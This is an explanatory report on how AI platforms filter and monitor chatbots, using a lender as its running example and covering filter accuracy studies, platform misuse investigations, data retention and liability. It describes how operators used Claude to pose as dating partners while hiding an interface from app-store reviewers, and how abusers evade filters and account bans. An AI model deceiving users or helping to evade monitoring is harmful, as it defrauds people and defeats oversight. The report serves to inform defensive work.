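Banned topics are the easiest rules to write. According to AWS's *Block denied topics to help remove harmful content*, a customer can define up to 30 topics, each in no more than 200 characters, with up to five sample phrases. Definitions must not contain exceptions, so the lender could ban the topic of skipped payments but could not add "except for borrowers with an approved hardship plan". It would have to withhold the right answer from borrowers with a plan or risk giving the wrong one to borrowers without a plan. The 30 definitions can total at most 6,000 characters, or roughly 1,000 words, which is short for a lending policy.

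An automated reasoning check can express more. AWS suggests using it to verify that financial advice follows compliance rules. The lender uploads its policy, Amazon's software turns it into logical rules, and the lender tests and refines them. Somebody has to either turn an instruction such as "treat borrowers in difficulty sympathetically" into a condition that software can test, or leave it out. The lender's software would also have to supply the relevant facts about each borrower.

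Rules on tool use handle exceptions best, because they can include an "unless" clause and use facts from the login token. The lender could require hardship status before the chatbot sets up a payment break, and the second borrower's request would then fail whatever the model had written. But this rule doesn't control what the chatbot says. It could still tell the second borrower to skip April, and the borrower could miss that payment without the chatbot using any tool.

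Writing tool rules takes less programming than it used to. With AgentCore, an administrator can describe a rule in ordinary language, and a model translates it into Cedar. Software then looks for logical errors, such as a rule that can never allow anything because it requires a customer to be in two membership tiers at once. It can also compare an old rule with a new one. In an example from AWS, a shop gives bulk discounts on orders of 50 items or more but excludes limited-edition products. The shop then limits the exclusion to orders of more than 200 items. An order for 73 limited-edition items would now get the discount, although the added condition may make the rule look stricter.

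This analysis can't show whether a rule matches the lender's legal obligations. If an administrator types a limit of 30 months where the policy allows three, the rule is still logical, so the software reports no error. To catch the mistake, the lender needs a set of test cases, with the right outcome recorded for each, and someone who knows the lending policy. Staff have to rerun the tests whenever the policy, the loan agreements or the model changes.

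## How accurate are the filters that platforms sell?

A filter is harder to judge than a rule on tool use because it makes some mistakes at any setting, and its value depends on how often it makes them. Independent figures for both recall and the false-positive rate are scarce for commercial filters. Even with both rates, the lender couldn't estimate how many of its alerts would be right without also knowing how much of its traffic is harmful.

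### A close test of one service

Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, measured both rates for Tuteliq Detect, a commercial service that screens messages for fraud and abuse. The test covered six kinds of harm: payment fraud (persuading a victim to send money to a criminal), recruitment of money mules (people who pass criminals' money through their own accounts), social engineering (manipulating people into giving up access or information), romance scams, gambling harm, and bullying. Several of these are more relevant to a lender than hate speech is, because people who are short of money are natural targets for offers of easy cash.

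The test set has 2,332 cases, all written by language models. About half are harmful, and 1,410 are in English. Tuzhykov deliberately made the harmless cases hard to tell from the harmful ones. Many, such as a bank's genuine fraud warning or a real job offer, share their topic and vocabulary with harmful cases. Others keep most of the words of a particular harmful message but drop the request for money or the pressure to act. A case counted as flagged if the service recommended some action, such as review by a moderator.

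On English text, recall ranged from 84.9% for payment fraud to 94.1% for mule recruitment. The false-positive rate ranged from 0% in three categories to 4.3% for social engineering. Across all six categories, the service flagged 88.6% of harmful cases and 1.3% of harmless ones.

Recall varied much more with who was speaking. Across all languages, the service flagged 95.1% of messages from perpetrators and 89.9% of messages from victims of ongoing harm, but only 63.6% of reports from bystanders. A daughter who tells the lender's chatbot that a stranger is moving money through her father's account would be a bystander, and the lender would want to know about the transfers. Tuzhykov sent these reports without the service's optional settings for reports of harm, so a customer who used those settings might get better results.

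The wrong setting can make a filter miss more cases, though. In a follow-up run, Tuzhykov labelled some conversations as coming from a helpline, and recall on them fell from 92.9% to 87.6%. A new release had come out between the two runs, but recall on unlabelled cases rose with it, so the label is the likelier cause. According to the vendor's guidance, such a label can lower the urgency of an answer. Lower urgency suits a helpline with a counsellor in the conversation better than a chatbot that answers alone.

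Tuteliq engaged a software company, ImproveIT Solutions, for the study, and ImproveIT commissioned and paid for it. Tuteliq supplied free access and could correct factual errors, but had no editorial control. It is somewhat reassuring that the study reports weaknesses. Outsiders can also request the test cases and rerun them, but they can't check the original decisions one by one because Tuteliq keeps its service's responses confidential.

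The artificial test cases are a more serious reason for doubt. Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini wrote nearly all of them, and recall was 93.6% on their English cases and 89.5% on their Ukrainian ones. As a control, Tuzhykov had Alibaba's Qwen model write a few more in English, and the service flagged only 19 of the 28 harmful ones, or 67.9%. The sample is small, but it suggests that recall on real people's messages could be well below the headline figure.

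### When harmful messages are rare

About half of the test cases were harmful. In most real traffic harm is much rarer, which lowers precision even if the filter works exactly as well as it did in the test. The calculation is:

precision = (recall × share harmful) ÷ (recall × share harmful + false-positive rate × share harmless)

The table shows how a filter with the overall English rates from Tuzhykov's test would perform on a million messages if 1% of them were harmful, and if 0.1% were.

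| | 1% harmful | 0.1% harmful |
|---|---:|---:|
| Harmful messages | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Correct flags | 8,860 | 886 |
| Missed harmful messages | 1,140 | 114 |
| False flags | 12,870 | 12,987 |
| Precision | 41% | 6.4% |

When 1% of messages are harmful, most flags are wrong. At 0.1%, a reviewer would read about 16 flagged messages to find a harmful one. The number of false flags hardly changes between the columns because nearly all the traffic is harmless in both, but the number of correct flags falls by 90%.

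The effect of these false flags depends on what the lender does with flagged messages. If staff read each one, they lose time and may stop paying attention to alerts that are nearly always wrong. If the software blocks flagged messages automatically, about 13,000 harmless messages in every million go unanswered, including some from borrowers who need to know what they owe.

The calculation may be too pessimistic for ordinary traffic, because Tuzhykov's harmless cases were built to resemble harm. But Tuzhykov warns that it may be too optimistic for a service whose traffic is mostly about money, dating or games. A debt-help chatbot routinely gets messages about missed payments, urgent transfers and bank details, so its harmless messages probably look more like the hard cases than most companies' do.

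If 0.1% of content is harmful, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 1.3% to about 0.09% for half of the flags to be right. A test of this size is too small to show whether a filter achieves a rate that low. In three categories the service flagged none of the harmless English cases, but each category had fewer than 120 such cases, so the true rate could be as high as 3.2%.

### Hate speech in test sets and in real traffic

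Researchers have studied hate speech more than any other harm. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) audited five commercial moderation services with about five million queries between March and August 2024. They used four English datasets in which half of the texts were hateful. The table gives their results on two of these datasets, one of long online comments with openly hateful language and one of social media posts that convey hate through stereotypes and implication.

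| Service | Open hate: recall | Open hate: false-positive rate | Implied hate: recall | Implied hate: false-positive rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Amazon Comprehend | 91.9% | 7.5% | 74.9% | 12.9% |
| Google Natural Language | 98.2% | 58.4% | 77.6% | 50.3% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 71.9% | 20.4% | 58.0% | 32.0% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 74.4% | 17.1% | 46.6% | 9.0% |
| Perspective (Google's Jigsaw unit) | 79.1% | 3.3% | 45.0% | 21.8% |

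Google's service had a recall of 98.2%, the highest in the table, but it also flagged more than half of the harmless comments. Each of the five services missed at least a fifth of the implied hate.

To find out why, Hartmann and colleagues swapped words for minority groups with words for majority groups in otherwise identical sentences, and calculated which words contributed most to the wrong decisions. The services relied heavily on the names of groups. They were more likely to flag harmless sentences that contained words such as "gay" and "Muslim", and they often missed hateful sentences that named no group. On one dataset, Google's service flagged 385 of 400 statements about Jewish people, though only 200 of the 400 were hateful. A filter with this fault could block a message from a borrower who explains that, as a Muslim, they want to avoid paying interest. The lender's overall false-positive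 rate might look acceptable even if most of the errors affected a few groups of customers, which could raise questions under discrimination law.

These results are from 2024, and several of the products have changed. OpenAI has since introduced a moderation model called omni-moderation. Microsoft now sells Azure AI Content Safety, which later studies tested instead of Content Moderator. Amazon Comprehend is a separate product from Bedrock's guardrails, so even the best figures in the table don't apply to the filter the lender would use.

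The datasets in which half the examples are hateful also don't show how such filters perform when hate is rare. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* by starting from every public tweet posted during 24 hours in September 2022. They sampled 540,000 tweets across eight languages and four English-dominant countries, and three trained native speakers labelled each tweet. On average across the languages, 0.29% of tweets were hateful.

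The researchers then ran Perspective and several openly available classifiers on the samples. No threshold gave both high precision and high recall in any language. They also compared average precision, which summarises a filter's precision over all its possible thresholds. A perfect filter would score 1, and one that ranked tweets at random would score about 0.003. Perspective scored highest in all eight languages, but only 0.31 in French, 0.11 in English and 0.02 in Turkish. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which the researchers simply asked to classify each tweet, reached high recall only with very low precision. Newer models may do better.

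Low precision is expected, given the earlier table. Perspective's recall of 79.1% and false-positive rate of 3.3% look respectable on a balanced dataset, but if only 0.29% of texts are hateful, its precision would be about 6.5%. Some of the remaining error may be impossible to remove, since even the human labellers agreed only moderately on what was hateful.

Tonneau and colleagues found that these filters, though too inaccurate to block messages by themselves, can still be very useful for choosing what people should read. About half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% of tweets that the best classifier scored highest. In a million tweets with 2,900 hateful ones, reviewers who read the top 32,000 would find about 1,450, or one in every 22. If they picked tweets at random, they would find one in every 345.

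When a filter ranks messages for human review, the amount of harm prevented depends on how many people are reading them. In a simulation that used the staffing Twitter's owner had reported, review prevented only about a quarter of users' engagement with hateful tweets. A lender can get the ranking from its platform, but it would still have to pay somebody to read the top-ranked messages.

### Specialised subjects

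A general filter may also miss harm because it doesn't recognise technical language. *EXPGUARD* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for ways to obscure high "haircuts" when valuing assets. In finance, a haircut is a reduction in an asset's stated value to allow for risk, so the user is asking for help misleading people about how risky the assets are. A filter that recognises only the everyday meaning of the word may classify the request as harmless.

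The researchers built a test of 2,275 items from finance, medicine and law. They collected technical terms from Wikipedia and had GPT-4o write harmful and harmless questions about them. Three models from different developers then labelled each item, and the researchers kept it only if at least two chose the same category. Bank employees checked the 964 finance items, but no specialists checked the medical and legal ones.

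Choi and colleagues report F1 scores, which are high only when precision and recall are both high (the formula is twice their product divided by their sum). On this test, OpenAI's moderation service scored 0.5%. Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety scored 14.1% overall and 6.0% on the finance questions. For comparison, a filter that flagged everything would score 67% on a test in which half the items were harmful.

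Scores this low mean the services flagged hardly any of the harmful questions. OpenAI's service looks for categories such as hate and violence, and a polite request for help with tax evasion fits neither. The problem is mainly a gap in coverage, and it affects every customer who relies on the service alone. Filters based on language models did much better. Llama Guard 3, from the same family as the filter in Cloudflare's gateway, scored 71.1%, and an open model called WildGuard scored 84.4%.

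ExpGuard, the researchers' own model, scored highest, at 93.3%. It had an advantage because they had trained it on data produced by much the same process as the test. Trained without the specialised data, it scored 85.3%, about level with WildGuard. Several of the researchers work for KakaoBank, a South Korean bank that supported the study, but they published the data, code and model, so others can check the result.

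The bank employees marked a question as unsafe only if it clearly sought illegal conduct or a way around the law, so the test measures whether a filter can spot a customer who asks for help with wrongdoing. Even a score of 93.3% wouldn't show whether the lender's chatbot gives good advice. For example, the test doesn't cover a chatbot that quotes last year's late fee to an honest borrower.

*Poly-Guard* (2025) compares 19 guardrails, including Amazon's current type of filter, on cases written from actual policies and laws. On the cases based on the European Union's AI Act, Amazon's Bedrock guardrail had an average F1 score of 28.3%, with scores ranging from 0% to 65.5% across 27 risk categories. *Poly-Guard* reports that such variation was common among the guardrails, so an average can hide a poor score in the one category a customer cares about. The AI Act covers many matters that a general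 harm filter was never meant to detect, and Amazon may have improved the product since 2025. Still, a lender shouldn't assume that a filter for hate and violence will also detect breaches of a particular law.

### Who does the measuring

Most of the published comparisons that name the big platforms' current filters come from companies that sell rival ones. *A Comparative Evaluation of AI Agent Security Guardrails* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), written by employees of the company that makes DKnownAI Guard, compares that product with ones from AWS, Microsoft and Lakera, another security company. It ranks DKnownAI Guard first, with a recall of 96.5%. In July 2026 NeuralTrust tested its own filters against those of AWS and Microsoft, and also ranked its own first.

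The two comparisons give very different figures for the same rivals. Microsoft's recall, for example, is 83.9% in one and 33.0% in the other. Both figures could be accurate for what each company measured. Li and colleagues mixed attacks with requests for harmful content and counted a flag from either of two Microsoft checks as a detection, while NeuralTrust's figure is for one check on attempts to get round a model's safeguards. But a seller that chooses the task, the rival's settings and the test cases has a lot of influence over which product wins.

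Sellers that test their own filters can make choices that favour them. Li and colleagues took 1,018 cases from public datasets that labelled everything harmful, reviewed them, and relabelled 166 as harmless, so the seller decided which flags counted as errors. NeuralTrust wrote its cases to fit its own categories of harm, and admits that this gave it a "home-field advantage". It also says that it compared products at matched false-positive rates, but its table gives 2.3% for its own filter and 0.0% for AWS's. At those rates, if 1% of messages were attacks, about 29% of NeuralTrust's flags would be correct, compared with nearly all of AWS's. NeuralTrust's headline reported recall, the share of attacks caught, on which its own product was 18 points ahead.

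These figures are therefore poor evidence about which filter is best. They do show that buyers can't treat a vendor's test as independent, even when the vendor is open about its methods. A correct figure from a vendor can also mislead. Jigsaw's published scores for Perspective matched the results of Hartmann and colleagues on a dataset Jigsaw had released, but Perspective did much worse on the other three datasets.

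Public research bodies have less reason to favour a product. *GuardBench* (Bassani and Sanchez, 2024) comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which doesn't sell guardrails. Bassani and Sanchez chose 35 datasets from more than 100, using published criteria. For example, they excluded datasets labelled by an automated tool such as Perspective, since testing on those would partly measure agreement with the tool. They added five new datasets, four of them translations of prompts into German, French, Italian and Spanish, and released software that tests every model in the same way.

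GuardBench also lets vendors cite results they didn't produce. IBM Research's *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* reports that IBM's guardrail models took six of the top ten places on GuardBench's public leaderboard. The best of them scored 85% or 86%, while models from Nvidia and Meta scored between 76% and 82%. IBM had an obvious reason to publicise this ranking, but the ranking is better evidence than one IBM had made itself.

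GuardBench, an independent test by Bassani and Sanchez, ranks models by F1, but in 19 of its 40 datasets every item is harmful. A filter that flagged everything would get a perfect score on those 19, so the ranking probably favours strict filters over ones that leave harmless messages alone. The original comparison also covered only models that anyone can download, so it doesn't show the lender how the filters on Bedrock or Foundry compare.

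Some tests are partly independent. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* compares guardrails on 7,232 prompts from three public datasets. The firm partnered with Nvidia, whose models were among those tested, but says it did the analysis independently. It published every instruction it gave the models and reported missed harm and wrongly flagged messages separately, which makes the comparison easier to check than most. It tested only users' messages, so its results don't apply to filters on a chatbot's answers. Artificial Analysis also notes that guardrail testing has no common standard.

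### Testing on the lender's own messages

No public test can establish how precise a filter will be for a particular customer, because none contains that customer's traffic. The lender could measure the false-positive rate itself by running the filter without blocking anything and having staff read a sample of messages. If the filter flagged none of 3,000 harmless messages, the true rate would probably be below 0.1%. Someone who knows the business could read that many in a few days, and the lender would learn more from this than from any of the published comparisons.

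Recall is harder to measure this way. If one message in a thousand is harmful, a random sample of 3,000 contains about three harmful ones, which is far too few to estimate recall. The lender would have to collect real cases over time or write its own, including reports from relatives and messages that only hint at a problem. With 100 harmful cases, a measured recall of 89% would put the true figure for messages like these probably between 81% and 94%. Filters also generally perform worse when people deliberately try to evade them.

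The result won't stay valid for long. Even when Tuzhykov sent the same cases to the same release three times, 3.2% of them got a different decision at least once, and new releases came out almost daily. In the run that also labelled conversations by type, the next release caught 94.3% of harmful cases across all languages, up from 90.5%, but it also wrongly flagged 2.4% of harmless ones, up from 1.6%. If 1% of messages were harmful, the share of flagged messages that were actually harmful would have fallen from about 36% to 28%, and a customer would have noticed only that its staff had more false alarms to read. Tuzhykov therefore advises customers to record the release identifier with every decision, so they can at least tell which version of the filter made it.

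## What can a platform see across its customers, and what is hidden from it?

A filter examines one message or conversation at a time, so it can miss frauds that look harmless at that scale. In 2026 the operators of a network of dating apps used Anthropic's model Claude to pose as people looking for a partner. Claude ran about three quarters of the profiles, and gig workers ran the rest and handled the live video calls. Users bought coins to keep chatting. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. Claude's instructions resembled those of an ordinary role-play app, and neither the deception nor the payments were visible in any single exchange.

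The operators had more than 20 versions of the app and a special interface that appeared only while Apple or Google was reviewing it. Anthropic was better placed than the app stores to connect the versions, because all the conversations ran through its service. This view across customers is the best argument for oversight by platforms. If criminals tried the same trick on the chatbots of a dozen lenders, each lender would have a few odd conversations in its logs, but a platform that served all 12 could recognise a campaign and cut off any of its own customers who were behind it.

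### From a signal to a ban

An investigation starts with a signal, which is a reason to look more closely. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists four sources of signals: detection tools, the company's enforcement team, intelligence partners and public information. So even a platform with good classifiers relies partly on tips from outside.

Investigators then look for other accounts that belong to the same operation, because banning one account achieves little if its owner has thousands more. Much of this work uses metadata, such as when an account is active, where it connects from and how it pays, rather than the text of its conversations. Anthropic reports that operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba used nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers as training data for Alibaba's own models. When Anthropic banned those accounts, the operators quickly moved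 their traffic to a second pool. Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation so that it can act against all of them together.

Human reviewers check the evidence because the same text can have an innocent or a harmful purpose. The platform may then warn the customer, as OpenAI does over repeated high-risk requests, or ban the account immediately. Anthropic can also require proof of identity and bans accounts that don't provide it.

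Some bans are mistakes. Between July and December 2025, Anthropic received about 52,000 appeals from banned users and overturned 1,700 bans, about 3% of the number of appeals. This figure doesn't measure how often bans are wrong, because some wrongly banned users never appeal and Anthropic decides the appeals itself. A lender whose chatbot depends on one account would want to know how quickly a person reads an appeal.

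The last step is to share what the investigators found. In the dating-app case, Anthropic gave details to Apple and Google, and to the AI companies whose models had written the gig workers' suggested replies and generated the profile pictures. Each company had seen only part of the operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that such activity is seldom limited to one platform and may involve several models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an influence operation, probably Russian, that returned to ChatGPT to write video prompts that seemed meant for other companies' models. OpenAI could read the prompts, but the videos would have been made elsewhere.

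### The bans of October 2026

On October 8, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* that it had banned two groups of accounts, one from Russia and one from Iran. The Russian operators ran a supposed research centre in Latin America and tried to damage Ukraine's reputation there. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that they used ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. But Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) describes their main use as writing internal reports to an unknown superior.

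These reports are useful to investigators because people use them to explain their plans to their bosses. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes other accounts that used ChatGPT to polish work reports, which revealed how the operators tried to avoid detection. A filter that looked only for propaganda would probably have let these reports through. The platform still saw only part of the centre's work, because local employees, who apparently didn't know whom they were working for, used no AI to produce much of the published material.

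The Iranian operators pitched articles to news sites under the names of seven invented journalists. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles, the first from July 2025 and the latest from October 2026. The campaign therefore lasted about 15 months and was still placing articles in the month OpenAI announced the bans, though these dates don't establish when the operators began to use ChatGPT.

Threat reports like these show that platforms find and stop some serious misuse, but not how much they miss. Suppose a platform finds 50 operations in a year. If it missed five, it caught 91% of all operations, and if it missed 950, it caught 5%, but it could publish the same 50 case studies either way. A rise in bans is also hard to interpret, because it could mean more misuse or better detection.

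The published cases aren't a random sample of the detected ones either. Anthropic chose the cases in its September report because they were notable and new. Its separate analysis of 832 accounts banned for malicious cyber activity included only those about which it had enough detail, so the statistics leave out the cases it understood least.

The absence of cases is just as hard to interpret. Apart from one campaign to copy a model's abilities, Anthropic's September report includes no misuse of its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, which have stronger safeguards. There is some evidence that the safeguards helped, since staff at the Chinese company Zhipu gave up on Fable and switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another US company's leading model because they thought those had weaker safeguards. But Fable 5 came out in June and the report covers activity only up to August, so attackers had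 little time to use it and investigators had little time to find them. A platform could better estimate what share of misuse it catches by having testers imitate known operations from disguised accounts and counting how many its investigators detect.

### What the contract puts out of sight

An investigator can search old conversations only if the platform has kept them. Ansari recorded from company documentation in May 2026 that Google's standard abuse monitoring keeps data for 90 days, while OpenAI keeps it for 30 days by default. Some OpenAI customers keep their content out of the abuse logs. A stricter option, zero data retention, also turns off storage for the customer's own later use.

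Under zero retention, an automated check can still read a message while the model is answering it, but the platform can't go back and search the message later. If a platform identifies a fraud script on the 20th, it can search for it in the stored traffic of other customers, but it can't tell whether a customer with zero retention received or sent it on the 5th. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across several messages without showing them to staff, may restore part of this ability to look back.

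The companies have recently reduced the exemptions from data storage for their most capable models. In 2025 a Google Cloud customer could apply for an exemption under which Google stored no prompts. For designated advanced models, Google Cloud's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum* now counts as the customer's instruction to store data, overriding any earlier choice. Google Cloud says a company's administrators can prevent staff from agreeing to the addendum. On Bedrock, a customer can select a mode in which AWS stores nothing, but AWS then blocks requests to any model that requires retention. Customers in one AWS programme are exempt until December 31, 2026, after which AWS will keep all their traffic to those models for up to 30 days.

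AWS made no such change for Claude models released before Fable 5. This leaves an odd gap, because nearly all the misuse in Anthropic's September report involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The new rules make sense if the aim is to prevent the worst attacks that a very capable model could assist. They do much less to prevent romance scams, for which an older, cheaper model is good enough.

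### Who receives the signal

When a cloud provider sells another company's model, the two companies must decide who looks for misuse. Google monitors use on Google Cloud to enforce Anthropic's terms, and it keeps prompts and answers for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for up to 30 days because Anthropic requires it. AWS runs its own checks on Bedrock. Under its *Abuse detection*, as of April 2026, AWS could share anonymised statistics from its classifiers with model developers, but not customers' inputs or outputs.

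Bedrock briefly shared its Fable 5 traffic with Anthropic to give the developer a wider view. *AWS Bedrock to require sharing data with Anthropic*, a post by TomAnthony on the forum Hacker News, quoted the explanation that this would let Anthropic detect misuse "not visible from a single exchange".

Now that AWS has stopped sharing this traffic, customers have more privacy, but no company can see activity across all the platforms. Suppose a fraud ring uses Claude through 100 accounts on Bedrock, 100 on Google Cloud and 100 with Anthropic directly. Each company can examine only its own 100 accounts. Anthropic might learn from anonymised statistics that fraud was rising on Bedrock, but not that the accounts there belonged to people it had banned the week before. The companies would have to exchange identifying details about particular accounts to find that out.

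### Traffic in disguise, and traffic that never arrives

Encryption protects a borrower's question on its way to the platform, but an ordinary hosted model needs the readable text to answer it, so the platform still has access to it. Running the model inside a sealed part of the chip could keep even the cloud company from reading the conversation. Ansari found that none of the four companies studied offered this through their standard model interfaces, though some rented out sealed machines on which customers could run their own software.

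Resellers are a more immediate problem, because the platform sees the reseller's account but not the people behind it. Anthropic reports that Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, secretly forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days, using 5,380 fraudulent accounts that mostly seemed to be in Singapore or Japan. The customers thought they were using Moonshot's own model, Kimi.

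A criminal can also pose as an honest customer by stealing its access key. During one series of break-ins, attackers stole AI access keys from their target's software suppliers and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. If somebody stole the lender's key, the abuse would appear under the lender's name. A sudden change in the account's activity could alert the platform, but banning the account would also shut down the chatbot for borrowers.

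A platform sees nothing when a deployer downloads an open model and runs it on its own machines. A deployer can have a legitimate reason to do this, as when a bank prefers it for privacy. But a banned customer can do the same, so cutting off access may stop the misuse or may only move it where the platform can't see it.

### Two customers at war

Microsoft and Anthropic have each had to answer for what a military did with their technology, and neither could see enough to answer fully.

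Employees and the press had raised concerns about Israel's use of Microsoft's products in Gaza. In May 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that its reviews had found no evidence that the Israel Ministry of Defense had broken its terms. It added that it couldn't see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds. In August, *The Guardian* reported that an Israeli military unit was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud, to store recordings of phone calls collected through mass surveillance of Palestinians. Microsoft, whose terms forbid that use, hired a law firm to investigate.

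In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft's president told employees in September that the company had disabled some of the ministry's storage and AI services and had never looked at the ministry's content (Smith, 2025). Investigators had used Microsoft's own business records, such as financial statements and emails, which supported parts of *The Guardian*'s account, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands. Smith thanked the newspaper, whose sources had "information we could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments".

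Microsoft evidently had the records of storage use somewhere before the article appeared, but the earlier review hadn't led to any action. A large amount of data in a Dutch data centre is not suspicious until somebody explains what it might be. In this case, the metadata only helped to confirm an existing allegation.

Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* later confirmed that the findings had not changed. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* objected that nobody had examined the contents of the military's data, so the investigation couldn't establish everything the unit had done. Microsoft has promised closer checks before it signs national security contracts and has opened a channel for employees to report concerns anonymously. These steps address the problem where Microsoft can see it without reading customers' files. But according to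 press reports that Microsoft cites, the ministry planned to move the data to a competing cloud, so the alleged surveillance may have continued after the ban ended Microsoft's part in it.

Anthropic knew even less about the use of its model. On February 28, 2026, a missile hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran, and killed an estimated 120 children. US forces were choosing targets in Iran with the help of the software company Palantir's Maven Smart System, which ran Claude among other AI tools. In June, The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had been asked about the strike in an interview and had said "we don't know exactly how these models were used". He thought, however, that the use had respected Anthropic's principle that a human makes the final decision.

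The Next Web points out that the two statements are hard to reconcile, since a company that doesn't know how its model was used can't know whether people followed the principle. Amodei may have been relying on the contract's terms or the military's assurances. Those are reasons to expect that a human decided, but Anthropic had not checked.

With access to the logs, Anthropic could have learned whether anyone had asked Claude about the building and what it answered, but not whether an officer examined the target carefully or approved it in seconds. Critics of the system worry about rushed approvals because US forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. To find out how the target was approved, Anthropic would have needed information from the people who used Maven, and an army at war has strong reasons not to give a software supplier a record of how it chooses targets.

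### The price in privacy

Anything that would have let Microsoft or Anthropic see more would also have exposed more of what their other customers do. People tell a debt-help chatbot about illness, divorce and lost jobs. If a platform keeps those conversations for its investigators, thieves can steal them and courts can demand them. Deployers also have secrets to protect. When Bedrock began to require customers to share Fable 5 traffic with Anthropic, Securosis complained in *AWS Destroyed the Value Proposition for Bedrock* that the service had become "first-party Anthropic, with fewer features". For such customers, the reason to pay for Bedrock was that it kept their data inside Amazon's systems.

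Anthropic's investigation of Moonshot shows how far this surveillance can extend. In the forwarded requests, Anthropic found a user, probably connected to the Chinese military, analysing camera footage of one person's movements. It also found an engineer's working passwords for systems at several large companies. The first discovery may well have been worthwhile. But both users believed they were talking to Kimi, so they had no reason to expect Anthropic might read what they wrote.

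Defenders of monitoring can reply that platforms often don't need the text. Metadata can reveal a stolen key, a network of fake accounts or a reseller, because the people behind them connect, pay and send requests differently from ordinary customers. Anthropic often disrupts networks like the dating-app one through general checks for account abuse, and the individual conversations in the dating-app case looked innocent. Billing records are also enough to answer a few questions about large computing jobs.

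This reply is right only for some kinds of misuse. Ansari considered 12 combinations of an adversary's role and skill. Identifying accounts and tracing requests was relevant to six of them, and was adequate in two, partly adequate in two and inadequate in two. The Russian operators banned in October connected through VPNs, which hide a user's location, but many legitimate users do the same. The operators' internal reports revealed much more about their purpose, but a person or a program had to read them. Metadata can also be intimate. A record that someone opens a lender's debt-help page at three every morning reveals a good deal about them, even without the text of the conversation.

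A reasonable compromise would be for the platform to monitor everyone's metadata and let staff read content only after a specific signal, recording who read it and why. This would protect most borrowers, who will never give staff a reason to look, but it would miss some operations that behave like ordinary customers. The platform would also have to keep conversations for at least a few weeks so that staff could still read them after a signal. If the lender insists on zero retention, its borrowers gain privacy, but when a fraud is discovered at another lender, the platform will be less able to tell this lender that the same fraud reached its chatbot a month earlier.

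## Who is answerable when a platform's control fails?

Suppose the lender's chatbot wrongly tells a borrower to skip April's payment, no filter stops the answer, and the borrower defaults. The borrower's complaint goes first to the lender, which chose to use the chatbot. Whether the lender can recover anything from the platform depends mainly on their contract. Some laws also impose duties directly on the platform or the developer, but the most relevant ones in the EU don't apply yet.

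### The company behind the chatbot

In the Canadian case Moffatt v. Air Canada, Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's website chatbot about bereavement fares after a death in the family. The chatbot said passengers could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days, although another page of the site ruled out claims after travel. In February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

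Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot's answers, and that it hadn't taken reasonable care to make them accurate. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but the tribunal reached it using only the ordinary law on careless statements. A lender could hardly defend itself by blaming Amazon's filter, which was never meant to check repayment terms.

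### Suing the vendor

A US case tests whether people can also hold the software vendor liable. As Chang recounts in *Algorithm as Agent* (2026), Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screened applicants with Workday's software. All of them rejected him, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday, not the employers, for discrimination.

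Workday replied that the laws in question bind employers, and that it wasn't Mobley's employer. Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that the court refused to treat Workday as an employment agency because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. But the court accepted that Workday could be the employers' agent, since they had plausibly delegated to it their traditional job of rejecting and advancing applicants. Maynard Nexsen's *Emerging Liability for AI-Driven Hiring Tools* notes that the laws define an employer to include its agents, so this was enough for the claims to proceed.

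In May 2025 the court gave preliminary approval for a collective action on age discrimination, which lets other applicants join the case against Workday. Workday then argued, according to the trade publication HR Dive, that the age discrimination law doesn't protect job applicants from neutral practices that happen to disadvantage older people. In June 2026, according to the law firm Freeman Mathis & Gary, the court let disability claims proceed on the theory that the software may rely on signs such as gaps in employment, which can reflect illness. These rulings decide only which claims can go forward, not whether Workday discriminated.

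If the agency theory survives, it will matter most for platforms that make decisions for their customers. An agent platform whose software decided which of a lender's borrowers got a repayment plan would resemble Workday, while a cloud company that screens the lender's chatbot for hate speech would not, because the lender hasn't delegated any decision about borrowers to it. A court would also need to find that the law on lending extends to agents, as the employment laws do. Even if a vendor is liable, its customer may be too.

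### The rule for banks

Banking regulators allow a bank to outsource an activity but not its responsibility for it. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks and many other financial firms since January 2025. Under DORA, firms that buy computing services from outside must "at all times, remain fully responsible" for meeting their obligations under financial services law. The US banking agencies took the same position in joint guidance in June 2023. A bank that uses a third party has the same duty to operate safely and obey the law, including consumer protection law, as if it did the work itself.

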